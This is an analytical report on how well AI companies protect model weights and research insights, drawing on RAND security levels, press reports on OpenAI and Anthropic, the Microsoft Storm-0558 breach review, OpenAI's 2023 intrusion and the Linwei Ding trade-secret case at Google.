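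To protect a company's insights, employees would have to know which of their ideas are secret, keep them from colleagues outside the project, and remain careful at conferences and among friends. These restrictions are more burdensome than those on weights because they affect conversations and daily work throughout the company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a company may choose different security levels for the two, such as the fourth for its weights and the second for its insights.

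### How OpenAI and Anthropic rate

Anthropic and OpenAI first published frameworks in 2023 that tied safety requirements, including security, to the capabilities of their models. RAND observed in 2024 that such frameworks did not yet include concrete plans for security measures, and offered its security levels as a rough blueprint. Outsiders have since used the levels to judge the companies, although RAND said they were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

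On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3, according to Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Reuters could not independently verify the report. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a separate analysis, also describes the security of frontier AI companies as "broadly equivalent" to SL3.

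Brianna Rosen, who once worked at the White House on the National Security Council and has since examined how both companies handle security, told the *Financial Times* that they were "not even fully" at SL3. SL3 is the first level meant to stop an employee who decides to steal the weights, so a company that falls short of it may be exposed to theft by its own staff as well as by foreign states. A single overall rating doesn't show which measures a company lacks, such as strict limits on copying or a good system for reporting concerns.

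Anthropic disputed how the assessments had been characterised, and said that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. The objection is reasonable, because RAND itself recommends that companies at SL3 give outside testers the system's design, its code and a set of employee credentials. Reviewers without such access could miss good defences, but they could also miss forgotten copies of the weights, and would have little chance to see whether employees report mistakes or challenge a suspicious request. Actual break-ins provide another check. According to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026), researchers from a small Indian security firm got into OpenAI, though this does not by itself mean they could have reached the weights.

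Anthropic had already conceded much of this in a risk report in August 2026. According to Faisal, the company said that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as its Claude Opus 4. It described two kinds of attacker as "out of scope" for its current safeguards: sophisticated insiders, and states that combine several software flaws unknown to the software's makers. It also said that no frontier developer, which would include OpenAI and Google DeepMind, met the necessary standard, and that it was investing heavily to meet it.

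Anthropic's admission is stronger evidence than the anonymous ratings, since a company has little reason to exaggerate its own weaknesses. Its claim about competitors deserves less weight, because Anthropic cannot inspect their systems either and benefits if everyone looks equally exposed. The admission does not settle whether Anthropic meets SL3, which depends largely on whom it counts as a "sophisticated" insider. SL3 covers a disgruntled employee, or even a senior researcher acting alone, while an agent trained and placed in the company by a foreign intelligence service belongs at SL4 or above.

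The ratings also apply only to weights. Two days before the *Financial Times* story, the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to the encryption that protects data worldwide. A spy might obtain such a discovery from a document or a careless employee without accessing the weights, so a company could reach SL4 for its models and still have the discovery stolen.

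Rosen proposes mostly structural remedies, which Mehta (2026) lists in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*: isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and restricting employees' access to sensitive information. All of these could slow the development of new models, which helps explain why a company racing its competitors might put them off.

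Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said that the companies "could do a lot more and should frankly be required to". She is not completely independent, since RAND thanked her as one of the experts who contributed to its 2024 report. But a legal requirement would address the problem of competition, because a company that slowed down to protect its weights would know that its rivals had to do the same. Rosen also wants the government to give companies classified threat assessments and access to specialised expertise.

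## What breach investigations and incidents at AI companies show

After a breach, investigators can reconstruct what a company's staff actually did, which questionnaires and expert interviews don't record. The most detailed official verdict on a company's security culture is about Microsoft, in the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board was a panel of US officials and private-sector experts that examined major cyber incidents.

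### The key that opened every mailbox

When someone signs in to Microsoft's email service, an identity system issues a token, a piece of data that the service accepts as proof of the user's identity. The system signs each token with a secret key. Anyone who has the key can forge tokens and enter mailboxes without a password.

Storm-0558, a hacking group with ties to the Chinese government, obtained a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. In May and June 2023 it used the key to read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals. The victims included the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

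The key should have stopped working by then, because companies regularly replace, or "rotate", signing keys to limit how long a stolen one is useful. Microsoft had automated this for its business customers, but staff still rotated consumer keys by hand, and infrequently. In 2021 Microsoft stopped rotating consumer keys altogether because of a major cloud outage that it linked to the manual process. It had not yet automated rotation for these keys and had no alert for old ones, so the 2016 key, which it had meant to retire in March 2021, stayed in service.

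Because of another mistake, Microsoft's email service accepted the key for business and government accounts, though a consumer key should have opened only consumer mailboxes. Customers had asked for a single place to look up both consumer and business keys, and Microsoft provided one without adequately updating the software that was supposed to tell the two types apart.

Microsoft learned of the intrusion from the State Department, which had paid for a premium licence that included a log of access to its mailboxes. The department's security staff had written their own alert rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". The rule had raised false alarms before, and the activity it flagged in June 2023 could have been normal. The staff investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft within a day. The log was a technical control, but it worked because people routinely checked it. The board heard that few organisations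 analysed this log in detail.

### From a list of errors to a verdict on culture

The board concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". Most of the failures it described involved both a missing technical control and a human decision, though in some cases the decision is hard to identify.

| What went wrong | Missing control | Decision or habit behind it |
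|---|---|---|
| A 2016 key still worked in 2023 | Automatic rotation, or an alert for old keys | Microsoft stopped manual rotation after an outage and did not prioritise a replacement |
| A consumer key opened business accounts | A reliable check on the type of key | Unclear; engineers made the mistake while meeting a customer request |
| Microsoft did not notice the forged tokens | Detection of tokens that its own system had not issued | Microsoft put off redesigning an old system |
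| Microsoft could not find out how the thieves got the key | Sufficient logs | Unclear |
| In 2021 an engineer from a newly acquired company joined the network with a compromised laptop | A thorough check before connection | Unclear, and nobody has shown a link to the stolen key |
| A wrong public explanation stood for six months | None | Microsoft considered the error "not material" |

The last row is the clearest failure of norms. In September 2023 Microsoft said in a blog post that the thieves had probably found the key in a crash dump, a file saved when software fails. It soon realised that it had no evidence that any crash dump contained the key. It admitted this to the board in November, but did not correct the post until March 2024, after repeated questions. Meanwhile, customers believed that Microsoft knew how the thieves had got in. Software could not have fixed this, because someone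 had to decide that customers should know.

The pause in key rotation is also good evidence of the company's priorities. Customers notice an outage at once, while an old key causes no visible trouble until someone steals it. Stopping the manual process may have been sensible for a few weeks, but it is harder to excuse leaving the keys in place for two years without an automatic system or even an alert.

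The board also compared Microsoft with its competitors, which few breach investigations do. Google's analysts linked Storm-0558 to the group behind Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and more than two dozen other companies. Google later rebuilt its identity system so that, as far as possible, a database records every credential it issues, which makes forged ones easier to detect. Amazon designed its system so that a signed request can authorise only one specific action. The board found that all the other major cloud providers had worked to address this threat, so Microsoft can't easily argue that it was following normal practice. However, Google's better controls may owe as much to its experience of being attacked in 2009 as to a better culture.

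Other parts of the board's argument are weaker. One of the seven grounds for its verdict was that Microsoft's products are essential to national security and the economy. That is a reason to hold the company to a high standard, but not evidence about its culture. Another was a separate intrusion by Russian intelligence, which the board had not investigated. None of the seven grounds was about what Microsoft's staff believed. The board inferred a culture from a pattern of conduct, and wrote that any one of the failings "might be understandable" on its own. An understaffed identity team could have made some of the same errors at a company whose employees cared a great deal about security.

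The case shows how far a company's practice can depart from its official values. In 2002 Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, told all its employees that when they had to choose between adding features and resolving security issues, "we need to choose security". The board thought the company had drifted from this principle. It recommended that the chief executive and directors take direct charge of the culture, publish a plan with deadlines, and consider delaying new features until security had improved substantially.

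### Has Microsoft's security improved?

Microsoft had already announced its Secure Future Initiative (SFI) in November 2023, several months before the board reported. By April 2025 it had committed the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025). In its *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), Microsoft described the initiative as its way of building security into "culture, governance, and engineering".

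These figures measure effort, and Microsoft supplied them. In *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), Rob Joyce, who served on the board, also credits the company with "significant effort" to clear out old technology and improve basic security. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* was more sceptical of Microsoft's claim that this was the largest such project in history. Microsoft halted development of its core software during the security drive that followed Gates's email, but did not do so this time. This difference is a useful test of Microsoft's priorities because the board had asked it to consider delaying features.

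A company's security can improve without its culture improving. If Microsoft now rotates every key automatically, old keys will be less useful to a thief regardless of what Microsoft's staff think about security. Evidence of a change in culture would come from decisions that software doesn't make, such as whether managers delay a profitable product over a security concern, or how quickly the company corrects its next mistaken statement.

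### How a signing key resembles model weights

A signing key and a set of model weights are both digital files, and stealing either one gives the thief access to everything it protects. Storm-0558 could use a stolen signing key to enter almost any mailbox on the service, however strong the owner's password. Someone who steals model weights can similarly bypass the developer's safeguards.

Microsoft's leading theory of the theft also resembles the case of a researcher who copies weights to a team server for debugging. The company thinks an operational error let the key leave its secure environment, and the thieves then reached it in a debugging environment through an engineer's compromised account. Microsoft's debugging process at one time did not forbid moving crash dumps out of the secure environment. But the company has found no evidence that the theft happened this way, so the theory can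 only illustrate the danger.

A signing key is easier to steal than model weights because it is small enough to slip out inside another file, but losing weights is worse because the developer can't monitor or disable a stolen copy. Storm-0558 had to use its stolen key on Microsoft's own service, where it left traces that the State Department could find, and Microsoft ended the intrusion by revoking the key.

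### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The public learned of the incident more than a year later from a *New York Times* story, which The Star ran as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

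The public account does not explain how the hacker got in, so outsiders can't tell which technical control failed. It does show that employees discussed sensitive designs in a forum where one intruder could read them. The exposure depended on what employees were in the habit of writing there as well as on the forum's access settings.

OpenAI's response is disputed. Executives told the staff at a meeting in April 2023 but did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and seemed to be a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. By telling the whole staff, OpenAI was more open than many companies would have been. But it assessed the hacker itself, and investigators with access to intelligence might have been able to check that assessment.

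Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, thought the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports that he wrote a memo saying so before the incident and shared it with colleagues and some of the leadership. After the incident, he sent it to members of the board. Futurism reported his claim that this angered the leadership and that the human resources department gave him a formal warning and called the memo "racist" and "unconstructive". OpenAI dismissed him in 2024.

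Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI said it dismissed him for leaking information, which he disputes, and a spokesperson said his security concerns "did not lead to his separation". Both sides agree that he raised the concerns and later lost his job, but no public record settles why. If his account is right, OpenAI punished him for the kind of report to leadership that RAND wants companies to make easy. Even if OpenAI's account is right, other employees could have concluded that such reports are punished, because they saw a critic of the company's security leave and could not check why.

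### How Linwei Ding copied Google's secrets

The case of Linwei Ding is better documented because it went to trial. Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for the data centres where it trains AI models. According to the indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (US Department of Justice, 2024), he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account from May 2022 to May 2023. Prosecutors later raised the number to more than 1,000. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that combines thousands of them into a supercomputer. The charges did not involve model weights.

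During the same period, Ding was secretly planning a career in China. He accepted a job as chief technology officer of one start-up, then founded another, which he presented to investors in Beijing in November 2023. In one slide, he boasted of the computing platform he had helped develop at Google.

Google had technical controls. It required two-factor authentication, restricted sensitive documents to staff who needed them, logged file transfers and monitored some of them for leaks. Prosecutors had reason to present these measures favourably, because US law protects a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Ding got around the monitoring by pasting text and screenshots into a notes application, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them. The Wire China reported that a member of Google's security team testified that this removed the labels the monitoring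 software relied on, such as the author and original folder.

Other failures had more to do with people. In December 2023, while Ding was in China, an intern swiped Ding's badge at a Google building to make him appear to be at work. The intern testified that such favours were not uncommon after Google ordered staff back to the office that year. The favour was a lapse in norms. Employees probably thought of the badge as a way to record attendance, but Google also used it for security. According to the indictment, a system compared the location of each employee's badge with the location of their network connection and raised an alert if they differed. The system should have caught Ding, but Google failed to flag the discrepancy, either because the system malfunctioned or because nobody acted on its alert.

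Google had a better chance to stop Ding that same month. Its security team noticed that he had uploaded 66 more files, and on 8 December an investigator questioned him by video. It was one in the morning where Ding was, and the room was dark. The investigator closed the case after Ding said he had no plans to leave the company and signed a statement that he had deleted all the confidential material he held.

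Three weeks later an outsider told Google about the presentation in Beijing. Its staff then searched Ding's earlier activity for the first time and found the uploads of 2022 and 2023 in the company's logs. It is understandable that nobody had spotted them, since Google's monitoring recorded about three trillion data points a day, but harder to understand why nobody had searched the history of one employee already under investigation. Evidence at the trial showed that Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He must therefore have downloaded them after signing the statement.

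A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government, as The Standard's *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reported. The trade-secret convictions stood. In September the judge sentenced him to a year less a day in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing.

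It is unclear how much harm Ding did. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he passed the files to anyone, and an expert for the defence doubted that anybody could rebuild Google's system from them. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. It reflects badly on Google's defences that a thief this disorganised, and careless enough to advertise on a stage, went undetected for about 19 months.

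Ding's method would not have worked on weights, which nobody can paste into a notes application. But a person still has to review an alert about weights, and could accept a colleague's assurance just as Google's investigator did. A company could reduce that risk by requiring a check of the employee's full transfer history before anyone closes such a case.

### Hindsight and missing cases

All these accounts begin with a known breach, which affects how people judge what came before it. Once investigators know that thieves used a seven-year-old key, the decision to stop replacing keys looks reckless, though in 2021 it may have seemed a reasonable way to avoid another outage. In a fairer test, reviewers would rate the security cultures of several companies from their internal records, without knowing which had suffered a breach.

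Conduct that would be careless at an AI company in 2026 may have been defensible in early 2023, when the models were much weaker. In June 2024 Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said it would "probably not" be hugely harmful to society if someone else had the company's latest technology. Two years later Anthropic admitted its security was not good enough for its more capable models.

Companies that have not had a breach rarely open their records to investigators. Suppose investigators found careless habits at nine of ten breached companies. This would be strong evidence linking those habits to breaches if only two in ten other companies shared them, but no evidence if nine in ten did. The board's comparison with other cloud providers partly solves this problem for technical controls, but it did not cover how the companies' employees think or behave. Attackers also choose their targets.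 Storm-0558 went after Microsoft at least partly because American officials kept their email there, and a company with a worse culture but nothing worth stealing might never have had a breach.

The known cases are also unusual. Google learned the extent of Ding's theft from a tip, and Microsoft learned of its intrusion from a customer that had paid for extra logs. Without that luck, both companies might have continued to appear secure. A company that searches hard for intruders will tend to find more of them, so it may appear to have a worse security culture than a company that doesn't search.

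Nobody knows how many thefts from AI companies have gone undetected, so the lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that model weights are safe. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that security experts at major AI companies say they are "probably penetrated" by the Chinese Communist Party already. The remark is secondhand, and security staff often plan as if an intruder is already inside, so it is weak evidence that anyone has taken weights.
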